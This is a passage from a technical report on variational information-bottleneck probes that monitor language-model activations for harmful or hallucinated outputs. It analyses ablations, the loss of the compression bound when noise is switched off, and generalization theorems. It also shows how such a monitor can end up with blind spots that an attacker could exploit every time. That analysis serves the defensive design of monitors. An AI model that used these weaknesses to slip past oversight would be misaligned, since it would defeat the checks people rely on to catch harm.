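The μ² term in the penalty discourages large code values, as an ordinary L2 penalty does. Without the σ terms, the encoder can reduce its noise almost to zero, as Alemi and colleagues observed in their own networks. Removing the penalty in the ablation therefore probably removed both the pressure against large code values and most of the training noise, and either change could account for the result.

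Fixing the noise at σ = 1 reduces the penalty to ½μ² for each number in the code, which is exactly ordinary L2 regularization of the code. In *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020) trained image classifiers with dropout, fixed Gaussian noise and an L2 penalty on the noisy code. As they strengthened the penalty, the networks showed the kind of trade-off between compression and prediction that bottleneck theory describes. The researchers consider it unclear whether the benefits of bottleneck losses come from the information principle or from some unrelated mechanism.

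Autoencoders are networks that compress data into a code and then reconstruct the data from it. In *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019) observed that drawing the code at random amounts to adding noise to the decoder's input. They replaced the noise with other forms of regularization and generated images and molecules of comparable or better quality. They tested generation, not detection, but their results show that a variational method's benefits can be kept without the random code.

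For a detector, a more informative ablation would train the same encoder with tuned dropout, with tuned weight decay, and with fixed noise plus an L2 penalty, using several seeds for each. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021) ran much of this comparison for other tasks in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, where they adapted BERT, an early language model, to small datasets. They tested dropout, weight decay and mixout, which randomly resets some weights to their original values. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

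| Training examples | No added regularizer | Best of dropout, mixout and weight decay | Variational bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 58.7% | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| 1,000 | 74.7% | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| 3,000 | 79.6% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| 6,000 | 80.9% | 81.7% | 81.3% |

With few examples, the bottleneck beat all three alternatives. With 3,000 or more, its advantage on this task disappeared, as one would expect of a regularizer. The bottleneck also consistently beat plain BERT across 50 random seeds on three other small datasets, and it gave better results on 13 of 15 datasets from other sources.

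Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues provide the best evidence here that a variational bottleneck can help more than the usual regularizers when labels are scarce. But they retrained the language model, whereas a monitor leaves it frozen. They also did not test fixed noise with an L2 penalty, so their results don't show which part of the bottleneck helped.

Another control tests whether an extra trainable layer would work as well without a bottleneck. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a noisy bottleneck between a frozen language model and its output layer, meant to stop the model from reproducing copyrighted books. The bottleneck reduced the number of extractable passages more than a standard trainable layer did. The VIB-Probe ablation supports a similarly limited conclusion, that the bottleneck improves detection beyond what the extra layers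 provide, because both versions had the same layers.

### A weight of 0.0003

At VIB-Probe's maximum β, the penalty is very cheap. A code that costs 100 nats, or 144 bits, adds

0.0003 × 100 = 0.03

to the loss. By comparison, guessing 50% for every case gives a cross-entropy of 0.69. A code could therefore carry more than a hundred times as much information as a yes-or-no label and pay little for it. In the ImageNet experiment, β was 0.01, about 33 times higher, and the 45-bit code added about 0.31 to the loss.

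So the ablation's large effect needs explaining. One possibility is that a large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, which drives the cross-entropy so close to zero that a penalty of 0.03 is no longer small by comparison. Another is that the penalty is the only training signal for code numbers that don't help prediction, so it pushes them towards pure noise however small β is. AdamW may strengthen this effect because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weak but steady signal can still produce steps of ordinary size.

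Zhang, Wu and colleagues write that the code keeps "minimal sufficient statistics", meaning everything relevant to the label and nothing else. They do not report the size of the penalty after training, which would at least give an upper limit on the information in the noisy code. Because training penalizes each bit so lightly, good detection scores alone don't show that the code is close to minimal.

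### No noise when the alarm runs

Even a reported number of bits would not describe the detector that an operator uses. During training, the classifier receives z = μ + σε, but in use the team sets z = μ to keep the score stable. This removes the noise that limited the information and makes the code a deterministic function of the activations.

For example, suppose the code is a single number, and 1,000 equally likely activation vectors have code means spaced evenly from −1 to 1, all with standard deviation σ = 0.5.

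| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Average penalty in training | 0.70 |
| Upper limit on the information in the noisy code, from its signal-to-noise ratio | 0.61 |
| Information in the code without noise | 9.97 |

Neighbouring means are 0.002 apart, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 hides nearly all the differences between them. Without the noise, each mean identifies its vector exactly, and the code carries log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits. The 0.70-bit bound was correct for the training channel but does not apply to the deployed one.

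Switching off the noise when testing is standard practice. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also use the mean code, as do Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*. Bai, Guo and colleagues train a noisy bottleneck between the part of the model that processes images and the part that produces text, to reduce hallucinations rather than detect them.

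Two results support this practice. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) compares codes from variational autoencoders, which use the same kind of noisy encoder. On MNIST, a classifier did better with the mean code than with randomly drawn codes. In tests on deliberately altered digits, Alemi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between switching off the noise and averaging over 12 random codes.

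These results are compatible with the loss of the bound. Training with noise favours a classifier whose decisions don't depend on tiny differences in the code. Its weights stay the same when the noise is turned off, so the regularizing effect can carry over into use. The limit on how much the code reveals about the activations does not carry over. An operator who stores the mean codes, for example, cannot cite the training penalty as a limit on what someone could recover from them about users' prompts.

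An operator could keep the noise on to preserve the bound, but the alarm would then be partly random. If a case's average score exceeds the threshold by half the noise's standard deviation, the alarm would miss it about 31% of the time. Averaging over several draws makes the alarm steadier, but each draw reveals more about the activations, and n draws can reveal nearly n times as much as one.

The lower bound on label information still holds without noise, as it does for any probe, provided the operator measures the log loss with the noise off. The operator should also set the alarm threshold with the noise off, because the alarm will run on noiseless scores.

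### A detector that borrows only the idea

Other detectors are based on the bottleneck idea but don't train a bottleneck. *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Bhatt, 2026) presents one called PCIB. Its premise is that a fact is a robust compression of the source text and should survive rewording, while a hallucination is fragile. A language model paraphrases each claim in an answer, and a second model estimates how well the source supports each version. The "stress" score measures how much those estimates change. Standard classifiers, such as a random forest, combine this score with others, including one for how strongly the answer depends on the source.

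The best version of PCIB reached an AUC of 0.87 on a sample of 200 cases, half of them hallucinations. With so few cases, sampling error alone is about 0.05 in either direction. PCIB has no encoder, compressed code or β, and it uses the model's text and output probabilities rather than its activations. Its results therefore cannot show whether a compression penalty improves a monitor, and the variational bounds do not apply to it.

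## What an optimal bottleneck keeps and discards when labels are clear-cut

Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe VIB-Probe's code as keeping everything relevant to the label and nothing else. If every activation vector has exactly one label, theory shows that such an ideal code contains only a copy of the label. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) works out the consequences for the bottleneck method.

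They point out that most classification training sets give each input only one label, because each input occurs only once. The same is usually true of a monitor's training set, because two cases rarely have identical activations. The labels can be wrong, as long as each activation vector has only one. Kudo (2025) gives an exception in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, where several doctors diagnose the same patient. A monitor's training set would also be an exception if it kept conflicting verdicts from several raters on the same answer.

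### A curve with one corner

Two limits apply to every code. It cannot carry more information about the label than about the activations, and it cannot carry more than the label's entropy, H(Y). With clear-cut labels, the best codes reach these limits, so a code that may keep R bits about the activations can carry at most

min{R, H(Y)}

bits about the label. On the information plane, this curve rises in a straight line, one bit for one bit, until it reaches H(Y), and is flat from there on. A copy of the label sits at the corner.

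Such a simple formula is unusual. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026) proved in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* that computing the curve is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every distribution unless P = NP. They list clear-cut labels as one of the few cases with a known exact answer.

Kolchinsky and colleagues show that very crude codes reach every point on the rising line. Each code equals the label with probability α and a fixed default value otherwise. It depends on the activations only through the label, so all its information about the activations is also information about the label. Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the code from the origin to the corner.

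They call these solutions trivial because the compression comes from dropping the answer at random. Nothing in the objective makes an image classifier under a tighter limit merge border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots. A monitor that distinguishes several kinds of harm has the same problem. The objective penalises merging a dangerous category with harmless cases no more than merging it with a similar danger, if the two are equally common.

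### The same best code for every β

The copy of the label is also the best code at every β between 0 and 1:

−I(Z;Y) + β·I(A;Z) ≥ −(1 − β)·I(Z;Y) ≥ −(1 − β)·H(Y).

The first step holds because I(A;Z) is at least I(Z;Y), and the second because I(Z;Y) is at most H(Y). Both are equalities for the copy, so no code has a lower loss. At β = 0, every code that identifies the label does equally well, regardless of how much else it keeps. At β = 1, all the codes on the rising line have the same loss, and above 1 a constant code is best.

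In the earlier example of invented entities, the activations left some doubt about the label, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 changed which of the three codes was best. With clear-cut labels, the ideal code is the same at VIB-Probe's β of 0.0003 as at 0.9. Kolchinsky and colleagues see this as an advantage for a designer who wants the corner, since β needs no tuning. But adjusting β cannot produce a code between the corner and a constant.

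The result also implies that the exact penalty does not protect against wrong labels. On the training set, a code that copies every label, including the wrong ones, has the lowest possible loss. If a bottleneck monitor resists label errors, the cause must be something else, such as the limits of its encoder or training that ends before the encoder has memorized every case. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) penalized a different quantity, the information that a network's weights hold about the training set. When they gave images random labels, a strong enough penalty stopped the network from memorizing the labels.

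### An alarm that should fire in 1% of cases

If 100 of every 10,000 cases are harmful, the label carries only 0.081 bits. Setting α to 0.9 gives a code that randomly misses one harmful case in ten and never fires on a harmless one. It fires in 0.9% of cases, so its entropy is 0.0741 bits. Subtracting the entropy due to the random misses, 0.01 × 0.469 bits, leaves 0.0694 bits of information about the label. The table compares this code with three others.

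| Code | Harmful cases missed | False alarms | I(A;Z) in bits | I(Z;Y) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the label | 0 | 0 | 0.0808 | 0.0808 |
| Misses one harmful case in ten at random | 10 | 0 | 0.0694 | 0.0694 |
| Catches all harm, but fires at random on 0.37% of harmless cases | 0 | 36 | 0.0694 | 0.0694 |
| Never fires on one type of harm that makes up a tenth of the total | 10 | 0 | 0.0741 | 0.0694 |

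The first three codes all lie on the optimal curve, so a code can be the best possible for its number of bits and still be unsafe, letting through 10 of every 100 harmful cases. The code with random misses and the code with random false alarms occupy the same point on the curve. Most operators would much rather review 36 false alarms than miss 10 harmful cases, but the bottleneck objective scores the two codes equally.

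The code with a blind spot is the most dangerous of the four, because an attacker who finds the blind spot can use it every time. It lies slightly below the curve because its misses depend on the activations, which adds 0.0047 bits to I(A;Z). At β = 0.0003, this raises the loss by about 0.0000014 bits, far too little to steer training away from the blind spot.

When β is below 1, the copy still has a lower loss than any of the faulty codes. The code with random misses is optimal only if β equals 1 or the designer limits I(A;Z) to 0.0694 bits.

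One possible remedy is to change how the objective measures information about the label. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (2026) keeps I(A;Z) as the compression term but replaces I(Z;Y) with a broader family of measures based on decision theory. Such a measure might weight misses more heavily than false alarms, though the designer would have to decide by how much.

### Labels that are almost clear-cut

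Beyond the training set, some activation vectors will leave real doubt about the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that their results then hold approximately. Let ε be twice the share of cases whose label departs from a fixed rule. For a yes-or-no label, the margin in bits is

γ = 3ε·log₂(1/ε) + 5ε.

For any β between 0 and 1, the best code carries at least H(Y) − γ/(1 − β) bits about the label and at most H(Y) + γ/β bits about the activations. The trivial codes come within γ bits of the best achievable label information at every point on the curve.

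This bound is weaker for rarer labels. If one label in 2,000 breaks the rule, γ is 0.035 bits. At β = 0.5, the best code for an evenly split label must carry at least 0.93 of the 1 bit available. For the 1% alarm, the guarantee is only 0.011 of 0.081 bits, and raising it to 0.072 bits would require exceptions to fall to one in 20,000. These are worst-case bounds, so the best code may be much closer to the corner than they require.

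*Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (Armstrong, 2026) gives an exact result that also covers uncertain labels. An optimal code depends on the activations only through a sufficient statistic. For a yes-or-no label, the code therefore keeps no more information about the activations than a single score, the probability of "yes". When labels are clear-cut, this probability is always 0 or 1, so the score is a copy of the label.

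### The squared objective and the handwritten digits

To reach the points between a constant and the copy, Kolchinsky and colleagues square the compression term and minimize

−I(Z;Y) + β·I(A;Z)².

On the rising line, both information terms equal some number r, so the loss is −r + βr². This is lowest at r = 1/(2β), unless that exceeds H(Y), in which case the copy is best. Beyond the β where the copy stops being optimal, each value selects a different point on the line. For the 1% alarm, the copy remains optimal up to β = 6.2. When β is about 7.2, the optimum is 0.0694 bits, and the code that randomly misses one harmful case in ten is an exact solution. The squared objective lets a designer control compression, but any compression beyond the corner loses label information.

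Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, proved that any penalty that increases with I(A;Z) at an ever-steeper rate works, not just squaring. They also derived how much compression each β produces. One of their penalties lets the designer choose a target in bits, and on handwritten digits it brought the code close to the requested 2 bits for a range of β values.

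Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the theory on the MNIST digits, using a network that reduced each image to two numbers and added Gaussian noise to them. They trained 20 networks for each β and kept the one that did best on the objective. With the ordinary bottleneck loss, they found only three solutions on the training images.

| β | Information about the image | Information about the digit | Pattern in the code |
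|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 11.5 bits | 3.3 bits | ten spread-out clusters |
| Above 0, up to about 0.45 | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits | ten tight clusters |
| Above about 0.45 | 0 | 0 | one cluster |

The theory predicts these three solutions, but with the last switch at β = 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the difference to practical limits, including errors in estimating information and imperfect optimization. Alemi and colleagues' variational networks began to fail on the same digits at a much lower β, perhaps partly because their penalty overstates the information in the code.

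With the squared objective, the number of clusters fell gradually, from ten at β = 0.05 to six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. The groupings had no obvious meaning. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues also saw the information drop in steps that matched the number of clusters, but they had no proof of why this happens.

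Clear-cut labels also limit the 2017 claim that later layers of a network trade label information for compression. If a network classifies every training case correctly, each layer must contain all the information about those cases' labels, because later layers cannot recover what an earlier one has lost. The layers can differ only in how much other information they keep. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby demonstrated the trade-off on a task with deliberately noisy labels.

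### Failures that nobody labelled

The following argument is a derivation made here from the definitions, not a result taken from one of the papers. Let Y′ be any property other than the label, such as a second kind of failure. If Z is a copy of Y, then knowing one is the same as knowing the other, so

I(Z;Y′) = I(Y;Y′).

If the two properties are independent, this is zero. A second probe trained on the stored codes could then detect Y′ no better than chance, no matter how many labelled examples it had, even if the failure was clear in the original activations.

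An optimal bottleneck can also discard nearly all the information about a property that is not independent of the label. Suppose the monitor learned to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, which make up 1% of cases, and the operator later wants to find requests for help with fraud, which also make up 1%. No request is both. A case with no alarm then has a 1.01% chance of being a fraud request, compared with 1% across all cases. The code carries 0.00015 bits of information about fraud, out of a possible 0.081.

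The argument extends to every code on the rising part of the curve. For clear-cut labels, the chain rule for information gives

I(A;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(A;Z|Y),

where the last term is what the code reveals about the activations beyond the label. On the rising line, the first two quantities are equal, so the last term is zero. If Z can depend on Y′ only through the activations, it follows that I(Z;Y′) ≤ I(Y;Y′).

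A theorem by Achille and Soatto supports the same conclusion. They call any property that affects the input but is independent of the label a nuisance. If a code keeps all the information about the label, what it reveals about a nuisance N obeys

I(Z;N) ≤ I(A;Z) − I(A;Y),

and with clear-cut labels, some nuisance reaches this limit. At the corner of the curve, the right-hand side is zero. They present this as a benefit, because a classifier should ignore irrelevant changes such as a shift or rotation of the image. But by their definition, a dangerous failure that is independent of the label is a nuisance too.

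### When the loss matters

Any monitor that outputs a single score also discards most of this information, so the loss is not specific to the bottleneck. An operator who records only the alarms keeps at most 1 bit per case. Amjad and Geiger similarly argue that once the training objective includes the final decision, the compression term appears useless, because the decision already compresses.

Kudo reaches a similar result for ordinary cross-entropy training. If the network is flexible enough and no input has conflicting labels, the optimal output sits at the corner of the curve for the training set, even without an information penalty. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards targets such as 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, moves the output down the rising line. But Kudo found codes that beat label smoothing by the bottleneck's measure on a dataset with several human labels for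 each image.

The discarded information therefore matters only if someone uses the code for more than the original alarm. An operator might store codes instead of activations to save space, train a second monitor on them, or search them for outliers, as one method for detecting reward hacking does. All three uses are subject to Armstrong's warning that one must check separately for each task whether a summary keeps everything relevant.

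### How much real codes keep

Trained networks usually keep more than an optimal bottleneck would. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found that a network trained only to classify faces by gender also learned to recognize race and identity, including races absent from its training data. For some tasks, attempts to censor the unwanted attributes did not prevent this.

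Kudo tested a property that was independent of the label. The images showed everyday objects partly covered by a randomly chosen handwritten digit, and the network learned to name only the object. Kudo then trained a new classifier to identify the digit from the network's last hidden layer. Label smoothing made the digit much harder to recover but did not significantly change accuracy on the objects. If the digit had represented a second kind of failure, an operator could not have told from the accuracy figures that the layer had lost most of the evidence for it.

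Armstrong's analysis shows that, in this report's convention for β, a code whose loss is δ nats above the optimum can hold at most δ/β nats about the activations beyond the sufficient statistic. With β = 0.0003, an excess loss of 0.001 nats allows up to 3.3 nats (4.8 bits), about 60 times the information in the 1% label. But the extra bits need not concern the failure an operator will later look for.

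In the MNIST networks, even a small β collapsed each digit into a tight cluster, so training can also come close to the optimal bottleneck. An operator who plans to reuse a monitor's codes can measure how much information they have lost by choosing a second behaviour with known labels, training one probe on the codes and another on the activations, and comparing the two probes on new cases.

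## Theorems linking compression to error on new data

A bottleneck can give a monitor a guarantee only if a theorem limits the generalization gap by the number of bits in the code. The theorems proved so far don't do this for most bottleneck monitors. Some apply only if the encoder was chosen without using the training examples. Others cover a trained encoder but add a term for what it has learned from those examples. In all of them, X is the encoder's input, which for a monitor is the activation vector A.

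### The 2019 conjecture

Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby proposed the best-known bound in 2019. As Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, state it, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

gap ≤ √[ (2^I(X;Z) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ].

A code with I bits sorts inputs into about 2^I groups. A yes-or-no classifier that sees only the group can label the groups in 2^(2^I) ways. The standard error bound for a finite set of classifiers has the logarithm of the number of classifiers in its numerator, and here that logarithm is proportional to 2^I. Once the code holds more than a few bits, removing one bit tightens the bound about as much as doubling the training set.

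The table gives the conjectured limit for 1,000 examples at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

| Information in the code | Conjectured limit on the gap |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.048 |
| 1 bit | 0.053 |
| 5 bits | 0.13 |
| 10 bits | 0.72 |
| 20 bits | 22.9 |

Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the limit on their difference is useless at about 11 bits or more. The upper bound for the best ImageNet code of Alemi and colleagues was 45 bits. Lowering the limit to 0.1 for a code that large would require almost two quadrillion examples.

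Kawaguchi and colleagues consider the proof of the conjecture incomplete. They also note a more basic flaw in the proof, which treats the encoder as independent of the training data even though a bottleneck is normally trained on that data.

### An encoder that memorizes its training set

*Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) showed why this matters. In a concrete version of their example, a developer has 1,000 different activation vectors, 500 of them from harmful cases, and half of new cases are also harmful.

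1. During training, the encoder stores the 500 harmful vectors.
2. In use, it outputs 1 if it reads one of the stored vectors and 0 otherwise.
3. The classifier raises an alarm when the code is 1.

This monitor makes no errors on the training set. A new vector almost never matches a stored one exactly, so on new data the monitor misses practically every harmful case and is wrong half the time. The gap between its error on new data and its training error is therefore 0.5. Yet the code carries almost no information about new activations, because it is almost always 0. Even if it carried a full bit, the conjecture would allow a gap of only 0.053.

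More compression would not rule out this encoder because, as Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out, its code on the training set is a copy of the label and therefore optimal. A variational bottleneck has the same weakness because its KL penalty depends only on the codes of the training examples. An encoder that memorized those examples can give them the same codes as one that found the real rule.

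Requiring a smooth encoder does not help either. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) describes a similar counterexample in which the encoder has a narrow, smooth bump around each training input. Without a limit on how steep the encoder may be, the bumps can be so narrow that new inputs almost never land on one.

These examples show what can happen when I(X;Z) is small, but they don't show what training usually produces. For instance, VIB-Probe's scores on cases outside its training set show that it did more than memorize its training cases.

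### Few bits spread over many rare cases

The conjecture also fails for some encoders that were fixed in advance. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved a bound for this situation, using the code's entropy H. To keep the gap below ε, it is enough to have

n = (2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples. The allowed gap appears in the exponent, which makes the requirement enormous. For a code with one bit of entropy and a gap of 0.1, the formula gives about 10²⁰ examples.

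They also showed that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose 99% of cases share one code value and the other 1% are spread evenly over about 2^92 values. The entropy is only 1 bit. Suppose also that half of the rare values indicate harm, and that a monitor learns the correct label for every code value in its training set but treats unseen values as harmless. Even with a million examples, it has seen almost none of the rare values. It makes no training errors but misses nearly all new harmful cases, which are 0.5% of the total, so the true gap is 0.005. The conjectured limit on the gap would be 0.0017, about a third of that.

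Entropy is an average, so rare cases barely affect it, however many different values they take. The number of values a fixed code can take is a safer measure. If there are at most k, the argument about a finite list of classifiers is exact, and for a yes-or-no label

gap ≤ √[ (k·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ].

With 1,000 examples at 95% confidence, this gives a bound of 0.05 for two values and 0.60 for 1,024. An operator who sorts activations into a few groups by a rule fixed in advance therefore gets a guarantee without estimating mutual information.

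Two older results, by Shamir and colleagues (2010) and Vera and colleagues (2018), cover learned encoders. But Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found that both contain a constant at least as large as the number of possible inputs. For the 2017 task, which has 4,096 input patterns, the theorems would need billions of examples to guarantee a loss estimate within 0.1 for a one-bit code. In effect, they require a training set that contains every possible input many times, but activation vectors hardly ever repeat.

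### The theorem for a fixed encoder

Theorem 1 of Kawaguchi and colleagues applies when the encoder does not depend on the training examples:

gap ≤ G₃·√[ (I(X;Z|Y)·ln 2 + G₂) / n ] + G₁/√n.

The information is no longer in an exponent, and the theorem counts only what the code keeps about the input beyond the label, I(X;Z|Y). The three G terms stay roughly constant as n grows, according to the paper, but their size matters for a given training set.

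G₂ is large if a small change in the input can move the code from a common value to a very rare one, which is how the theorem accounts for the long tail of rare values. G₃ depends on the code values that the classifier gets wrong. For each class, the result is the sum of the square roots of those values' probabilities within the class, multiplied by √(2·number of classes), and G₃ is the largest of these results. G₃ is harder to deal with because the same sum without the square roots would be the error rate on new cases of that class, which is what the operator wanted to find out.

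Suppose a yes-or-no monitor has a code with K equally likely values in each class, and the classifier mislabels 5% of them. Then G₃ = 0.1·√K. With 1,000 examples at 95% confidence, the limit is 0.34 if the code carries 10 bits beyond the label, and 13.8 if it carries 20. The limit still grows exponentially with the number of bits, but through G₃ instead of the fraction.

Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that G₃ stays small if the probabilities of the mislabelled values fall off fast enough. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024) object in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* that this condition may not hold in general, in which case G₃ could dominate the bound.

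### The added term for a learned encoder

Theorem 2 covers an encoder trained on the same examples. Its main change is to replace I(X;Z|Y) with

I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S),

where φ is the trained encoder and S is the training set. The new term measures how much someone could learn about the training set by examining the encoder, averaged over possible training sets. For the memorizing encoder it is very large, because the 500 harmful vectors can be read straight out of it. The theorem therefore allows the gap of 0.5, and the counterexample does not contradict it.

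The bound is useful only if the added term is small. Even if G₃ were 1 and the other G terms were zero, a bound of 0.1 with 1,000 examples would allow only 14 bits for both terms together. Picking one of 100 encoders prepared in advance adds at most log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, which is within that limit. A network with millions of trained weights can add far more.

Sefidgaran and colleagues raise two further objections. The added term may itself grow as the training set grows, so the bound need not shrink at the advertised rate. And the G terms contain the randomness of the code, H(Z|X,Y), and the randomness of training, H(φ|S). Adding these back turns the sum into

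H(Z|Y) + H(φ).

This is a serious problem for a variational bottleneck, which compresses by adding noise. The noise lowers I(X;Z|Y) but raises H(Z|X,Y) by at least as much, so the bound does not improve. Switching the noise off when the alarm runs does not help, because I(X;Z|Y) then rises to the full H(Z|Y) of the noiseless code.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also deal with codes whose true information is infinite. The analyst may round the code into bins, provided the bound is raised by twice the largest change in loss that rounding can cause. Wider bins reduce the bits but increase this correction, so the choice of bins cannot make the bound arbitrarily small. An alarm is either right or wrong, so its loss is either 0 or 1. If rounding can flip even a few cases near the threshold, the largest change is 1 and the correction is 2, which makes the bound useless.

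They tested whether the two terms track the gap in experiments. They first trained 540 networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The lowest estimate of I(X;Z|Y) across the layers had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap in loss, and adding an estimate of the information in the weights raised this to 0.85. On a toy task, with 180 small networks trained to have about the same I(X;Z), the correlations were much weaker, at 0.38 without the weight term and 0.41 with it. The weight term helped there only after they rescaled it. In a third experiment, training with a bottleneck penalty made the compression measures worse at predicting the gap.

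### Description length instead of mutual information

Sefidgaran and colleagues replaced the bits with a quantity that can detect memorization. They imagine a second set of n cases from the same source and ask how long a message would have to be to describe the codes of all 2n cases. The recipient knows the inputs, the labels and the encoder, but the coding scheme must treat cases with the same label alike, so it cannot give training cases special treatment. If L is the length in nats and K is the number of classes, the gap averaged over training sets obeys

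average gap ≤ 2·√[ (2L + K + 2) / n ].

The memorizing encoder gives code 1 to the 500 harmful cases from training and code 0 to the 500 new ones. The message has to specify which of the 1,000 cases have code 1, which takes 689 nats, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose 500 cases out of 1,000. An encoder that identifies the true label in every case needs no message, since the recipient already knows the labels.

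| Encoder | I(X;Z) | Description length | Limit on the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the true label, old cases and new | 1 bit | 0 nats | 0.13 |
| Memorizes the harmful training vectors | almost 0 | 689 nats | 2.35 |

Mutual information ranks the memorizing encoder as the safer of the two, and description length ranks them correctly.

The theorem also applies to an ordinary variational bottleneck, but gives a weak limit. With the usual fixed prior, L is the KL penalty summed over all 2n cases, so it grows in proportion to n. If the penalty averages k nats per case, the limit is about 4√k, however many examples there are. It falls below 1 only when k is less than 0.0625 nats, or about a tenth of a bit. A code that carries a full yes-or-no label has a penalty of at least 0.69 nats, which gives a limit of at least about 3.3.

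A prior that depends on the label avoids this. Sefidgaran and colleagues let the network learn five priors for each class during training, which gave about 2.5 percentage points higher accuracy on CIFAR10 than the standard prior. A follow-up, *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025), derives similar bounds and uses a mixture of Gaussians as the prior. Both papers turn the theory into a better regularizer, but the accuracy gain does not guarantee low error on new data.

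The bound is still a loose guarantee. In the version that holds with 95% confidence for a particular training run, the limit for 1,000 examples is 0.27 even when L is zero. Calculating L also requires a second set of labelled cases, which an operator could use to count the monitor's errors directly.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) connects the two approaches. It splits the information between all the training inputs and all their codes into two terms, one for a fixed encoder and one for how much the encoder varies with the training data. The second term is at most the description length of the encoder's parameters. A developer would have to compress the encoder itself to control this term. At one bit per weight, the first layer of VIB-Probe's encoder alone would take over 100 million bits.

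### Which monitors the theorems cover

A monitor that compresses activations by a rule learned on other data meets the condition of Theorem 1, because only the final classifier learns from the labelled examples. The rule could be a projection onto principal components computed from a separate collection of activations. A developer who uses the labelled examples to choose the layer or the number of components must count that choice as information about them.

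For such a monitor, an older kind of bound is easier to use. It depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Sefidgaran and colleagues recover this bound from their framework. For a linear probe on d numbers, the VC dimension is d + 1. With 1,000 examples, the average gap is at most 0.37 for a probe on ten fixed components, and at most 0.13 if the score is fixed and only the alarm threshold is learned. For a probe on 4,096 numbers, the bound exceeds 1. Compression provides a guarantee here by reducing how many numbers the classifier reads, and the guarantee does not depend on mutual information.

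For a bottleneck probe trained end to end, such as VIB-Probe, the bound must come from Theorem 2. The probe's KL penalty limits what the noisy code reveals about each activation vector, but it does not limit I(φ;S), the information the encoder's weights hold about the training set. Reducing the first can even increase the second, because an encoder that adapts more closely to its training data can compress those data further. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe the larger I(φ;S) as a tradeoff for this compression.

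Achille and Soatto penalize the information in the weights, which seems to be the right term to target. Kawaguchi and colleagues object that the quantity they compute depends only on artificial noise added to the weights, and can be zero for a network that has learned much from its data. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* offers a valid alternative, in which the training set can influence the predictor only through a noisy channel of limited capacity. The paper presents this as a special case of known bounds, and suggests that a developer could limit how much information training releases.

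### How later papers cite the bounds

Some papers that use a bottleneck claim more from these results than the proofs support. In *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train robots to imitate demonstrations and add a bottleneck to the learned representation. They present the 2019 conjecture as a theorem and refer readers to the original paper for the proof. Their next theorem is the bound from Kawaguchi and colleagues, whose paper explains why the conjecture fails for a learned encoder. They also use the analysis to explain why a bottleneck makes robot skills more transferable, although both bounds assume that the data source stays the same. Their robots performed better with a bottleneck on standard benchmarks, a result that does not depend on either theorem.

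*Information-Theoretic Limits of Integrated Sensing and Communication with Finite Learning Capacity* (2025) starts from a valid bound based on how much information the learned parameters contain about the training set. It then cites the data processing inequality to claim that this quantity scales with I(X;Z). The inequality does not imply that, and the memorizing encoder is a counterexample: its code Z contains almost no information about the input X, but its parameters contain half the training set.

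*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) cites Kawaguchi and colleagues as implying that a network may generalize better if its training objective includes a bottleneck. The paper does not mention the added term in that passage, and it derives its own bound by a different method.

Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*. Their bound, for training language models to reason, replaces I(φ;S) with the squared size of the change in the model's weights. They argue that this change is small in reinforcement learning, so the bottleneck term dominates. This argument doesn't apply to a probe trained from scratch, because its weights have no useful starting point to stay close to. The paper also cites Saxe and colleagues as empirical support for the bottleneck principle, although their experiments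 are best known for challenging it.

### Testing on held-out cases

An operator can get a much tighter guarantee by testing the finished monitor on labelled cases that played no part in building it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on n such cases is within

√[ ln(2/δ) / 2n ]

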